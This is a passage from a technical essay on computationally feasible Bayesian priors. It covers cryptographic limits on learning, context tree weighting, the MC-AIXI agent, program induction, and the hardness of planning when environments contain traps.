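
- extrapolating sequences from an unknown fast process;
- learning to generate fresh samples from an unknown distribution;
- labelling examples nearly as well as the best small logical circuit does;
- learning a small circuit from labelled examples and from the answers to chosen questions;
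- guessing the labels given by a typical circuit slightly better than chance.

An efficient method for any goal on the list would yield efficient methods for all the goals below it. One-way functions rule out an efficient method for even the last goal, and therefore for all of them. They make it possible to build *pseudorandom functions*, which use a secret key to assign each input a bit that looks like a coin toss. A learner can study many inputs with their bits and still have no usable information about the next input's bit. Machine learning can still succeed in practice because the goals require a guarantee for all small circuits, and nobody claims such a guarantee for the methods in use.

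Even knowing the true process doesn't help. In *white-box learning*, the learner receives the program that generates its examples. One such program picks s and h at random, shows f(s) and h, and labels them with the even-or-odd bit from the construction above. A learner with this program can produce as many labeled examples as it likes, but it can do no better than chance on an example it didn't produce, because it doesn't know s. In general, an efficient learner can come close to the best possible forecasts in the white-box setting if and only if there is no one-way function of a somewhat weaker kind, whose definition may include an extra public string.

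In these cases, Kosoy's conditions for a frugal universal prior conflict with cryptography. A hypothesis with a particular seed written into it satisfies the condition on single hypotheses, because a reasoner who knows the hypothesis can run the generator. But the 2^n hypotheses of this form together violate the condition on learning. We could replace them with one short hypothesis in which the seed is random, but then even a reasoner who knew the hypothesis could not compute its forecasts. To satisfy both conditions, a prior has to exclude both versions and treat the generator's output as coin tosses. An efficient reasoner loses nothing by this as long as the seed stays secret, but if the seed leaks, a reasoner without the generator among its hypotheses cannot use it.

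### Learning with a simulator

Voitovych and colleagues obtain much better guarantees by changing what the learner has to predict. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an object, guesses a yes-or-no label for it, and then learns the right label. A fixed rule determines the labels, and the learner knows only a class of rules that contains it. The guarantees depend on the class's *VC dimension* d, the size of the largest set of objects that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, if the objects are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule labels every number above some threshold "yes", the class has VC dimension 1.

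If the numbers are independent, the gap between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" soon shrinks, and few new numbers fall into it. But a process with memory could always pick a number in the middle of the gap, where the learner can't tell which label is right. Voitovych and colleagues therefore give the learner a *simulator*, a program that produces sample runs of the process. The learner lists the ways in which the rules could label the simulated objects, builds one candidate rule for each, and then chooses among the candidates with odds that depend on their past success. If the simulator is exact, T sample runs are enough to keep the expected number of mistakes to about d · log T, however strongly the objects depend on one another. The running time is about T^d, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

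A learner who has no simulator can use a universal one, which in effect runs a randomly chosen program within a time limit. If nature's process has a description of K bits and obeys the time limit, the learner makes at most about

d · log T + d · K² · 2^K

mistakes, up to constant factors. Its running time is polynomial in nature's running time and in T^d. The result is compatible with cryptography because the learner sees each object before labelling it. The numbers could come from a pseudorandom generator, and the learner could still find the threshold without ever being able to predict the next number.

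But the mistake bound is useful only for very simple processes. With d = 1, the last term is about 400 million for K = 20 and about 10^34 for K = 100. Voitovych and colleagues mention another algorithm that reduces this term to about d · K but takes time exponential in T. Neither algorithm is strongly feasible, because the first may need an exponential amount of data and the second needs an exponential amount of time.

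The main difficulty is that the learner can only draw complete runs from the beginning. A *conditional* simulator continues from the data seen so far. With one, the regret is at most about √(d · T · (1 + D)), where D is the relative entropy of the true process from the simulator, in bits. The running time is polynomial, and the labels need not follow a rule in the class. With only complete runs, the learner may need exponentially many samples if the simulator is slightly inaccurate. If the labels don't follow a rule in the class, no finite number of samples is enough, even for thresholds.

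The universal simulator is quick to run from the beginning, but if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can continue it from arbitrary data. The same problem can arise with priors in general. A prior that draws a random seed and runs a fast generator on it is easy to sample from, but drawing a seed from the posterior, given the generator's output, means inverting the generator. If the generator is a one-way function, this is infeasible even when the data are typical of the prior.

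For some families of processes, however, the posterior is tractable. Voitovych and colleagues study *linear dynamical systems*, in which the next state is an unknown matrix times the current state, plus random noise. If the noise is Gaussian, a Gaussian prior on the matrix's entries is conjugate, so the simulator can sample a matrix from the posterior and use it to continue the process. They obtain a similar result for *Glauber dynamics*, a model from physics in which many on-off units influence one another and change one at a time. Its posterior has a single peak of a kind that random-walk samplers handle well. In both cases, regret grows like the square root of T, and the learner succeeds even when there is too little data to identify the parameters.

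These results assume an *oracle* that finds the rule in the class with the fewest errors on any set of examples. Finding that rule is easy for thresholds but NP-hard for some richer classes. The families are also far narrower than the set of all fast processes. The results show that a learner can handle strongly dependent data when the prior has the right structure, but not that one prior could cover a whole world.

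### Searching for the program

The cryptographic argument covers every efficient method, but stronger limits apply to methods that look for a program by trial and error. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, considers searches that get information about a candidate program only from its score, which is how much of the data it reproduces. These include Levin search, evolutionary methods and random walks over programs.

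Suppose a program has k settings with d possible values each, and the score doesn't change until every setting has its one correct value. The search must then try on the order of (d − 1)^k candidates in the worst case. Silva calls the largest number of settings that must change together the *coupling width*. Markov chain Monte Carlo over programs has the same problem.

Prior knowledge can reduce the search, but Silva proves that each bit of structure built into a search removes at most one bit of searching. If the only program that fits the data is 100 bits long, and a reformulation of the problem contains 40 bits of information about it, about 2^60 candidates remain in the worst case. The theorem applies only if the score records just whether a candidate reproduces the data exactly, a single program fits, and the reformulation preserves the structure of the problem.

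Reading the data more closely can avoid this computation. In one of Silva's examples, a program's k settings are the digits of a hidden binary number. Searching by score takes about 2^(k−1) attempts on average, or 537 million for k = 30. But a few arithmetic operations per setting are enough to recover the hidden number from the first number in the output. A lower bound on search by score therefore does not apply to inference in general.

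One-way functions also limit the alternatives. Silva proves that if they exist, every polynomial-time method fails on almost all targets in some family, even though each target has a short, fast program. Silva accepts this loss of coverage in their own system. Part of that system reconstructs, without using the score, how a program's operations must be connected. This is fast but finds only certain kinds of program.

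### The best efficient predictor

It may be unfair to compare an efficient reasoner with an ideal one. On a pseudorandom generator's output, an efficient predictor can do no better than give each bit a probability of 1/2, which is trivial to compute. So we might call a prior tractable if some efficient algorithm does as well on it as any efficient algorithm could.

This change of standard works only if we choose the competitors before nature picks the seed. For every 128-bit seed, there is a short, fast predictor that contains the seed and runs the generator to predict the data. The one with the right seed is never wrong. If we wait until we have seen the data and then compare a learner with the best short, fast predictor, we are comparing it with that one, and the original argument still applies.

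We should instead compare average performance over the random choice of process. A competitor must then be a single algorithm for all seeds, and it has no more information about the seed than the learner has. By this standard, cryptography is not an obstacle to predicting a generator's output.

In the long run, a polynomial-time mixture can match every predictor that runs within a fixed time limit, by adding longer programs as the data grow. But like Vovk's method for speed-limited hypotheses, it needs an amount of data exponential in a program's length before it includes that program.

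A useful learner would have to find good long predictors without checking them one by one. The cryptographic argument shows that it can't find the ones with seeds written into them. The argument leaves open whether a learner could find every predictor that relies on the kinds of regularity the world contains.

### Are natural data pseudorandom?

The argument needs only one family of hard sequences, so it doesn't show that such sequences are common. Cryptographers design generators carefully, but have still had to abandon many because they had detectable patterns. This suggests that being complicated isn't enough to keep a fast process free of detectable patterns, although a process could be hard to predict without being secure enough for cryptography.

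In experiments, Silva's system found programs for some sequences that look random. One of them lists the successive colours of the central cell under Rule 30, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells. The colours look chaotic, but a 74.5-bit program outputs the first 500. However, the starting row was known, and if it had contained 128 unknown cells, the system would have had to find those as well.

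The system found programs that both compressed the data and predicted their continuation for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, or 61%. Many of the sequences were duplicates, and it succeeded on only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones, or 29%. All the sequences came from cellular automata, a well-known encyclopedia of integer sequences, or the step counts of simple arithmetic procedures. They have short definitions, and mathematicians had already found many of them interesting, so the success rate is little evidence of how the system would do on weather records or street scenes. The system sometimes ran out of time or could not represent the program it needed, so its failures are not evidence of pseudorandomness.

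If encryption works, some real data are surely pseudorandom, but they usually come mixed with data that aren't. Someone who intercepts an encrypted video call can't predict the bits of the picture, but can predict how many bits will arrive each second and that the traffic will stop when the call ends. A reasoner that treats the encrypted bits as coin tosses loses one bit on each, as every efficient reasoner must, but it can still predict the rest of the data well.

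## Which broad priors can be used in practice?

The cryptographic argument rules out an efficient learner for everything that fast programs can generate, but some narrower classes that are still enormous can be learned efficiently. The clearest example comes from data compression. A compressor that assigns probability p to the next symbol can store it in about log2(1/p) bits, so the size of the compressed file is the total log loss of the forecasts. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) describes a compressor whose forecasts are exact Bayesian averages over a vast number of hypotheses, computed with a few operations per symbol.

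### Trees of contexts

The hypotheses are *tree sources*. In a tree source, the probability of the next symbol depends on the last few symbols, and how many of them matter depends on what they are. Here is one:

- If the last symbol was 1, the next is a 1 with probability 0.1.
- If the last two symbols were 1 and then 0, the next is a 1 with probability 0.3.
- If the last two symbols were both 0, the next is a 1 with probability 0.5.

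We can draw this as a tree whose root splits on the last symbol. The branch for 1 ends in a *leaf*, which holds the probability 0.1. The branch for 0 splits again on the second-to-last symbol. Each leaf corresponds to a *context*, a possible ending of the sequence so far, and every sequence ends in exactly one of these contexts.

A tree can have far fewer free parameters than a full table of contexts. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three symbols and a memory of five steps, where the full table has 486 free parameters and a tree with 13 leaves has 26.

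The reasoner knows neither the tree nor the probabilities at its leaves, so the prior has to cover both. To draw a tree from the prior, we fix a maximum depth D and toss a fair coin at the root. If the coin lands heads, the root is a leaf, and otherwise we split it into two nodes and repeat the procedure at each one. Nodes at depth D are always leaves and need no toss. If D is 3, the tree above takes five tosses, two for its splits and three for its leaves, so its prior probability is 2^-5. Small trees need fewer tosses and therefore get more weight. The sequence of tosses also describes the tree, so this is another prior that weights hypotheses by description length.

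The probability at each leaf has its own Beta prior with a = b = 1/2. If k ones and m zeros have followed a context so far, the next symbol after it is a 1 with probability (k + 1/2)/(k + m + 1).

### Averaging over every tree at once

For each context s, let E(s) be the probability that this Beta prior gives to all the symbols that have followed s so far, as if they were tosses of a single coin. The algorithm also computes a weighted probability W(s). At depth D, W(s) = E(s). At smaller depths,

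W(s) = ½ · E(s) + ½ · W(0s) · W(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the contexts that reach one symbol further back. The first term covers the trees that stop at s, and the second covers those that split there. The two weighted probabilities are multiplied because each symbol that followed s belongs to exactly one of the longer contexts. At the root, W is the mixture probability ξ(x) of the whole sequence.

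A context tree with D = 1 can learn the sequence 010101, which the reasoner who considered only coins could not learn. Suppose the symbol before the data was a 1.

1. At the root, E is 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 · 3/8 · 1/2 · 5/12 = 5/1024.
2. The symbols that followed a 1 are 000, which have probability 1/2 · 3/4 · 5/6 = 5/16.
3. The symbols that followed a 0 are 111, which also have probability 5/16.
4. The mixture is therefore ½ · 5/1024 + ½ · 25/256 = 105/2048.

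The tree that splits contributes 100 of the 105 parts, so its posterior probability is about 95%. We forecast the next symbol by adding a 0 to the data and repeating the calculation, which gives 90/2048. So the probability of a 0 is 90/105, or about 86%, while the coin reasoner still assigns it 50%.

With this prior, a less regular sequence can favor the simpler tree. Willems and colleagues use the example 0110100, preceded by a 0. At depth 1, the tree without a split gives this sequence probability 5/2048 and the tree with a split gives it 3/2048, so the simpler tree has a posterior probability of 5/8.

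Depth 1 allows only two trees. A tree of depth at most D + 1 is either a single leaf or a pair of trees of depth at most D, so each extra level roughly squares the number of trees. There are 5 at depth 2, 26 at depth 3, 677 at depth 4 and about 2^150 at depth 8. At depth 32, there are about 2 to the power of 2.5 billion.

The recursion averages over all of them exactly. A new symbol changes the counts only for contexts that match the end of the sequence, and there is one such context at each depth. The algorithm therefore updates D + 1 nodes per symbol, which is 9 at depth 8 and 33 at depth 32. It also adds at most D + 1 nodes to memory per symbol, however many trees the prior covers.

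The loss is small too. Take any tree with L leaves and prior weight 2^(−Γ), and choose its leaf probabilities with hindsight to fit the data. Over T symbols, where T is at least L, the mixture loses at most

Γ + L · (½ · log2(T/L) + 1)

bits more than this tree. The first term is the usual price of not knowing the tree, and the second is the price of not knowing the leaf probabilities. For the three-leaf tree above, with D = 3, the limit is about 36 bits over a million symbols. The bound holds for every sequence, not only on average, and its growth matches a lower bound that Jorma Rissanen proved in 1984.

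### Why the exact average is cheap

When a tree splits on the last symbol, the data that followed a 0 and the data that followed a 1 go to different subtrees. Independent coin tosses build the two subtrees, and their leaf probabilities are also independent. So the whole tree's prior weight times the probability it gives the data is the product of ½ for the split and one factor for each subtree.

This greatly reduces the computation. With 677 possible subtrees on each side, there are 458,329 pairs, but the sum over all pairs equals the sum over the left subtrees times the sum over the right subtrees, so it takes only two sums of 677 terms. The recursion applies the same factorization inside each subtree, alternating averages and products much as a probabilistic circuit does. The unknown probabilities at the leaves add little computation because the Beta prior is conjugate.

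Kontoyiannis and colleagues generalize the prior while keeping this advantage. They let the user choose the probability β of stopping at each node and allow any finite set of symbols, and their recursion remains exact. Replacing its average with a maximum finds the most probable tree, again in time proportional to D and to the length of the data, although this kind of search is NP-hard in general Bayesian networks.

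But suppose the contexts 00 and 11 share one unknown probability. We then have to pool their data, although they belong to different subtrees, so the sum no longer splits into a product. *Sparse Markov chains* allow any contexts to be grouped in this way. Kontoyiannis and colleagues say that this larger class lacks structure, which makes it hard to identify good models in practice. Context tree weighting is fast because the subtrees are independent, and the number of trees has little effect on its speed.

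### What a context tree leaves out

The same independence makes some simple regularities slow to learn. Suppose each symbol copies the one 20 places earlier with probability 0.9. A short program can express this rule, but a context tree can split on the 20th symbol back only after splitting on the 19 more recent ones. It therefore needs 2^20 leaves, about a million, and must learn the same probability of copying separately at each leaf. Its prior weight is about 2 to the power of minus a million, and it needs many millions of symbols before its forecasts are good.

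Hidden state causes a similar problem. For example, a coin might secretly switch between heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 about once in a thousand tosses. A good forecast depends mainly on how many of the last few dozen tosses were heads. Thirty tosses have only 31 possible counts of heads, but a tree that uses all 30 has a leaf for each of the 2^30 possible sequences. A smaller tree can still learn something from the last few tosses, but it loses much of the information.

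The maximum depth is a less serious restriction. Willems and colleagues mention a version without a maximum depth, whose loss per symbol approaches the lowest possible for every *stationary ergodic* source. The statistics of such a source stay the same over time and show up in any single long run, as they do for the secretly switching coin. So the prior is very broad in the limit, but this result gives no upper bound on how much data the reasoner needs before its forecasts are good.

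### An agent that plans with context trees

AIXI plans with a mixture over all programs, which no computer can evaluate. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaces this with mixtures of context trees, one mixture for each bit of a percept. The contexts include the agent's past actions, but the trees predict only observations and rewards. Updating the trees takes the same time per step however long the agent has been running.

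Comparing all possible futures, as AIXI does, would still take too long, so the agent uses *Monte Carlo tree search*:

1. Starting from the current history, it simulates a future by drawing percepts from the mixture.
2. Where earlier simulations have tried an action, it prefers actions that earned high rewards or that it has rarely tried. Beyond that point it chooses at random.
3. It updates the context trees on the simulated percepts, so that the plan takes account of what the agent would learn, and then undoes the updates.
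4. After several hundred or several thousand simulations, it compares the average reward that followed each possible first action.

With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the exact values for the chosen horizon. Veness and colleagues used horizons of only 2 to 12 steps. These are too short for the agent to see the benefit of much exploration, so during training they also made it take random actions, less and less often.

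They tested the agent on eight small tasks. In "tiger", for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the wrong door and gains 10 for finding the gold. It can also listen, which takes away 1 point and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. The table gives the resources the agent needed to play nearly optimally. One cycle is one action and the percept that follows.

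| Task | Cycles of experience | Seconds per decision | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid without landmarks | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
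| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The tasks use different reward scales, so their rewards can't be compared with each other. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average reward against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task where a comparison was possible.

One prior sufficed for all these tasks, which is impressive, but learning them took a lot of data. The agent needed half a million moves to master noughts and crosses, even though it could see the whole board and its opponent moved at random. Context trees cannot express "three in a row" as a single idea, so what the agent learns about one position transfers poorly to another.

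The tasks also required little planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler method that compared only first actions, simulating random actions after each, the scores hardly changed on most tasks. The exception was "extended tiger", where the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In that task, the agent has to listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door.

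The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent saw only part of the maze, through 16-bit observations that recorded which adjacent cells were walls, whether ghosts or food were in its line of sight, whether it could smell food nearby, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, and it kept improving with more experience and more simulations. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

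The agent's short memory may explain its trouble in corridors. Each cycle added 26 bits to the history, and the contexts reached back 96 bits, fewer than four cycles. The agent therefore played reasonably without anything like a map. This is evidence that a crude model can support sensible actions in a large world, but the prior hardly contains a sophisticated model of the maze. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

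### Choosing better contexts

Later work makes context trees more useful while keeping the recursion. Kontoyiannis and colleagues analysed about four million samples of electrical activity from neurons, with memory lengths up to 1,500. This is feasible because the algorithm stores only the contexts that occur. On real and simulated series, their exact average predicted better than four other methods for data with long memory. *Posterior Representations for Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) gives another form of the posterior that is easier to sample from. *The Bayesian Context Trees State Space Model for time series modelling* (2023) extends the method to real-valued data, using discrete contexts to build a mixture of models for the continuous values.

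Veness and colleagues note that the inventors of context tree weighting described extensions to three much larger classes in 1996, but that prediction with these extensions takes time exponential in D.

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) enlarges the class by letting the trees split on any yes-or-no property of the history that a logical language can express, instead of a single recent bit. For the noisy copying rule, splitting on "the symbol 20 places back was a 1" reduces the tree from a million leaves to two. For the secretly switching coin, a few properties such as "more than half of the last 30 tosses were heads" capture most of the useful information. The recursion works as before, because each split still divides the data into two separate parts.

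This moves the difficulty to the choice of properties. The tree tests them in a fixed order, so a useful property far down the list may be as expensive as a distant symbol. Yang-Zhao and colleagues found that averaging over every selection from a large list is computationally infeasible. Their agent first shortens the list, as follows:

1. It draws many random subsets of the properties.
2. For each subset, it uses past data to find the situations in which a particular reward is unusually likely.
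3. It removes the properties that are not needed to recognise these situations.
4. It keeps the properties that survive in a large enough share of the subsets in which they appeared.

The agent first uses a heuristic to shorten the list of properties, then computes the exact average over those that remain. The result is Bayesian with respect to the shortened list, but the mixture can no longer include a property that the heuristic has discarded. The agent performed well at controlling epidemics in large contact networks. This is a much larger world than noughts and crosses, but people supplied the logical language and the background knowledge.

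### Searching through programs

If the hypotheses are programs, nobody has to provide the right properties in advance. In *One model for the learning of language*, Yang and Piantadosi (2022) built a learner of this kind for *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One such language contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A context tree of depth 20 can check that the two numbers match only up to about ten a's, but a short program can produce strings of any length in the language.

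The programs combine a few basic operations, such as joining two strings, taking the first character, tossing a coin, testing a condition and calling a function again. Together these can express any computation. The prior comes from a grammar that builds programs by choosing operations at random, so long programs are improbable. The learner sees only examples that belong to the language.

No recursion sums over all these programs, because changing one part can alter the effect of every other part. Yang and Piantadosi therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo. They run five random walks in parallel, four of them slightly more likely than the first to accept a worse program. The walks occasionally swap positions, which makes the search less likely to get stuck.

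The score also gives partial credit by allowing for noise that may have removed characters from the end of a string and added others, so a program that writes aaa gives aaab a small positive probability. Partial credit guides the search toward programs that are nearly right, which avoids some of the blind guessing that Silva's lower bounds describe. The learner can also divide a program into as many as four functions, or six for the most complex language, and improve them separately. It limits the number of steps and recursive calls to keep each test short.

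The learner succeeded on most of 74 languages, often with fewer than ten examples. For strings of a's, then b's, then c's in equal numbers, it was nearly perfect after about 10 examples, while memorisation would need about 100,000 examples to do as well. It closely approximated a simple English-like grammar after a few hundred sentences. It also generalised from finite data to infinite languages, because "any number of a's" has a shorter program than "one, two or three a's".

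Yang and Piantadosi's method needed much more computation than context trees. Their searches took between one minute and seven days per language, spread over 15 amounts of data. The English-like grammar took seven days with 90 searches running in parallel.

Some of the learner's failures show how much the prior depends on the basic operations. The learner had difficulty with strings that contain equally many a's, b's and c's in any order, which are hard to express with these operations. A machine with only nine states can describe the order of English auxiliary verbs, as in "may have been being given", but the learner only approximated it. Yang and Piantadosi attribute this to the complexity of the language and the limits of the search. In principle, every computable language has positive prior probability, so in these cases the learner failed to find the right hypothesis in reasonable time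 or with the available data.

The successes also call for some caution. No program can decide in general whether two programs generate the same language, so Yang and Piantadosi compared only the 25 most common strings, or 100 for the English-like grammar. They also computed posterior probabilities from the best 500 programs the search found, so those probabilities don't show whether the search missed a better program.

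Yang and Piantadosi argue that building such a broad class into a learner is a modest assumption, since "all programs" takes fewer words to specify than most restricted classes. This is a good reply to the objection that a rich prior must contain a lot of prior knowledge, but it doesn't address how much computation the search takes. The English-like grammar used a handful of word classes instead of actual words, and they say it is unclear how to extend their learner to a vocabulary of thousands.

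Program search can handle real linguistic data when the programs are more specialised. *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* applies it to the rules that build words from sounds, using 70 datasets from 58 languages. The learned rules sometimes come close to those linguists have proposed, and the system can learn a new rule from one or a few examples. Fitting all the datasets together also yields a model of what the languages tend to share, which can be used as a better prior for the next language. But the system takes its representations partly from linguistic theory, so people had already done some of the learning.

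## Why is acting on a prior harder than predicting with it?

A predictor's forecasts do not change the data, so it can test all of its hypotheses against each new symbol. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. It has to weigh what an action would teach it against the reward the action would bring, and it may be unable to undo a mistake. A prior can therefore be easy to predict with and still very hard to act on.

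### Planning over beliefs

Suppose button A gives a reward of 1 either on every press or never, each with probability 1/2, and button B always gives 0.6. An agent with one press should choose B, because A gives only 0.5 on average. With two presses, it should try A first. If A gives the reward, the agent presses A again and gets 1. Otherwise, it switches to B and gets 0.6. The first press averages 0.5 and the second averages 0.8, for a total of 1.3, while pressing B twice gives 1.2.

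An agent that always takes the action with the best immediate forecast would never find this plan. To find it, an agent has to plan over *belief states*, the posteriors it might come to hold. Each action and observation leads to a new posterior, so the value of an action depends on the values of all the posteriors that could follow.

This planning can be hard even when updating is easy. Suppose there are ten buttons, each with its own unknown probability of giving a reward and its own Beta prior. The agent needs only 20 counters to predict, two per button. But after 100 presses, there are about 5 · 10^21 possible settings of these counters, and an agent that plans by working backwards from the last press has to evaluate every one. In the 1970s John Gittins found a shortcut for independent buttons when future rewards count for steadily less. The agent calculates one number for each button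 separately, and pressing the button with the highest number is optimal. This no longer works in general if pressing one button gives information about another.

Theorists treat an unknown environment as a special case of a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent does not see the whole state. The hidden part is the identity of the environment, which never changes. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that see the current state but don't know which of L possible MDPs they are in. One example is a robot that has no weather sensors and moves around a city where the weather affects how its wheels grip the pavement.

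Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning in partially observable MDPs is *PSPACE-hard*, even for an agent that knows all the probabilities. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is probably much larger. Chen and colleagues report that planning for a known list of MDPs is PSPACE-hard too.

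### Heaven and hell

Traps cause a problem even for an agent with unlimited computing power. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example with two environments. In one, button A leads to heaven, where the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step forever, and button B leads to hell, where it gets nothing forever. In the other, the buttons are swapped. The agent must press one of the buttons and can't find out beforehand which environment it is in.

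Suppose the agent presses A with probability p and then runs for T steps. Its expected regret is (1 − p) · T in the first environment and p · T in the second. These add up to T, so every policy has an expected regret of at least T/2 in at least one of the environments. A predictor that gave two hypotheses equal probability would lose at most 1 bit.

Regret may be the wrong standard here, because it compares the agent with a policy that already knows the right button. If a single hypothesis included a coin toss that decides which button leads to heaven, the agent's situation would be the same, but the best policy for that environment would also get T/2 on average, so the agent would have no regret. Regret therefore depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses, while Bayes-optimality does not. If the world has traps, it seems reasonable to ask only for a policy that is close to Bayes-optimal.

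### Finding a nearly best policy is NP-hard

Traps also make the Bayes-optimal policy hard to find, even when the prior is a short list of small, deterministic environments. We can prove this with the same kind of logical formula used to prove that inference in Bayesian networks is hard. The formula has n variables and m brackets, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or".

1. The prior gives equal weight to m environments, one for each bracket.
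2. In every environment, the agent goes through the variables in order and sets each one to true or false.
3. As soon as a choice makes the environment's own bracket true, the agent goes to heaven, which is worth 1 in total.
4. If the agent has set all the variables and the bracket is still false, it goes to hell, which is worth 0.

The agent has decisions to make only before it reaches heaven or hell, and until then it sees nothing except its own choices. So a deterministic policy is one fixed setting of the variables, and its value is the fraction of brackets that the setting makes true. The earlier formula, (X or Y or Z) and (X or not-Y or not-Z) and (X or W or Y), gives three environments. If the agent sets X to false and both Y and Z to true, it reaches heaven in two of them and hell in the other, so the policy's value is 2/3. Setting X to true leads to heaven in all three.

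The best policy has value 1 if some setting satisfies the whole formula, and at most 1 − 1/m otherwise. An efficient planner could therefore decide whether any given formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard. The problem is this hard even with only m environments, each with n + 2 states and two actions. In Kosoy's terms, Bayes-optimal planning with traps is not even weakly feasible unless P = NP.

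Even guaranteeing 90% of the best possible value is NP-hard, because Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no setting makes much more than 7/8 of the brackets true. The gap widens if the agent plays six rounds, each with a new unknown bracket, and reaches heaven only if it succeeds in all six. The best policy is still worth 1 for a satisfiable formula, but at most about (7/8)^6, or 0.45, for the others. There are now m^6 environments, which is still polynomial in m, so guaranteeing even half of the best value is NP-hard. With enough rounds, the same is true of any fixed fraction.

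If rewards are never negative, an agent with N hypotheses can get at least 1/N of the best value by planning for a single well-chosen hypothesis. Kosoy suggests looking for the best approximation that efficient algorithms can achieve, measured against a fixed baseline policy. The chained puzzle implies that for arbitrary lists of hypotheses, any such guarantee must get weaker as the list grows. Better guarantees would have to use special structure in the prior.

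Randomness makes exact planning even harder. Suppose visible coin tosses set every second variable and the agent sets the others. The agent can guarantee reaching heaven only if it has a strategy that makes every bracket true however the coins land. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem (one of the hardest in PSPACE), and *How Hard is RL* (2018) notes that the hardness proof for partially observable MDPs starts from this problem. The table shows how hard exact planning is over a polynomial number of steps, based on Chen and colleagues and the lecture slides *POMDP*.

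| What the agent knows | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|
| The environment, an MDP given as a table of its states | Possible in polynomial time |
| A list of deterministic environments | NP-complete |
| A list of random environments | PSPACE-complete |

Deterministic environments are easier to plan for because a policy can produce at most one history in each, so a complete plan is short enough to write down and check. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether Bayes-optimal planning is harder than NP, because good approximations would then seem less likely. Exact planning is apparently harder than NP when the environments are random.

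These proofs use environments that look alike until it is too late. Chen and colleagues consider the opposite case, where for every state and action, any two environments differ by at least δ in the probability of some outcome. With L possible environments, the agent can identify the true one with an error probability of ε in about log(L/ε)/δ² steps, whatever actions it takes. For a thousand environments, an error of 1% and δ = 0.5, this is about 46 steps, up to a constant factor. Planning then takes *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. They also prove that no algorithm can be much faster, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the planning time is roughly exponential in the number of steps needed for identification, which rises to over a thousand when δ = 0.1.

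### If mistakes can be undone

If hell led back to the start in the logic puzzle, the agent could pick one bracket at a time and play a setting that makes it true. It would reach heaven after at most m attempts, and the loss from failed attempts would be negligible over a long life. The agent would not need to solve the hard problem of finding the setting that satisfies the most brackets.

*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, is a general method for environments without traps. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, computes the best policy for that environment, follows it for a while, updates the posterior, and draws again. The version in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2014) draws a new environment whenever the agent returns to a chosen reference state. The agent plans for only one known environment at a time,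 so the method takes polynomial time when the hypotheses are a list of small MDPs. The agent explores because it sometimes draws a hypothesis under which an untried action is best.

Sampling a hypothesis and acting as if it were true is dangerous when there are traps. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 1% to the hypothesis that it can safely jump off a cliff and find treasure at the bottom. About once in a hundred draws, it will sample this hypothesis and jump. A Bayes-optimal agent would also take into account the hypotheses that make up the other 99%.

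*Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* presents another simple algorithm that adds a bonus to the reward of actions the agent has rarely tried. With high probability, the agent performs almost as well as the Bayes-optimal policy after a polynomial number of steps. However, this guarantee compares the two policies from the agent's current position, so it can hold even after the agent has jumped off the cliff, because no policy could do better from there.

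An agent can learn even about environments that contain traps if regular *resets* return it to a starting state. Human societies learn partly in this way, since other people can learn from one person's fatal mistake. But this doesn't work for a disaster that kills everyone.

Resets also help less if the environment changes between episodes. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) considers an agent that faces a long series of short episodes, each with its own rewards and transitions, and compares it with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Using a similar reduction from logical formulas, the paper proves that no algorithm that runs in polynomial time per episode can make the regret per episode vanish at a reasonable rate, even if the episodes last only a few steps. The proof assumes NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms. The fixed policies depend only on the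 current state and step, so they can't use earlier observations to work out which environment they are in.

### Guessing a password

Even without traps, an agent may need far more data than a predictor. In another of Kosoy's examples, the agent types bits into a terminal with an n-bit password. If all n bits are right, it enters a state that gives it a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it stays there. If any bit is wrong, it has to start again from the first bit, without being told which one was wrong.

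This environment is simple. Its description is a few fixed instructions plus the n bits of the password, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in roughly n steps. But for n = 20 there are 1,048,576 possible passwords, so an agent that knows nothing about the right one needs about half a million attempts on average, or roughly ten million steps, and loses almost that much reward.

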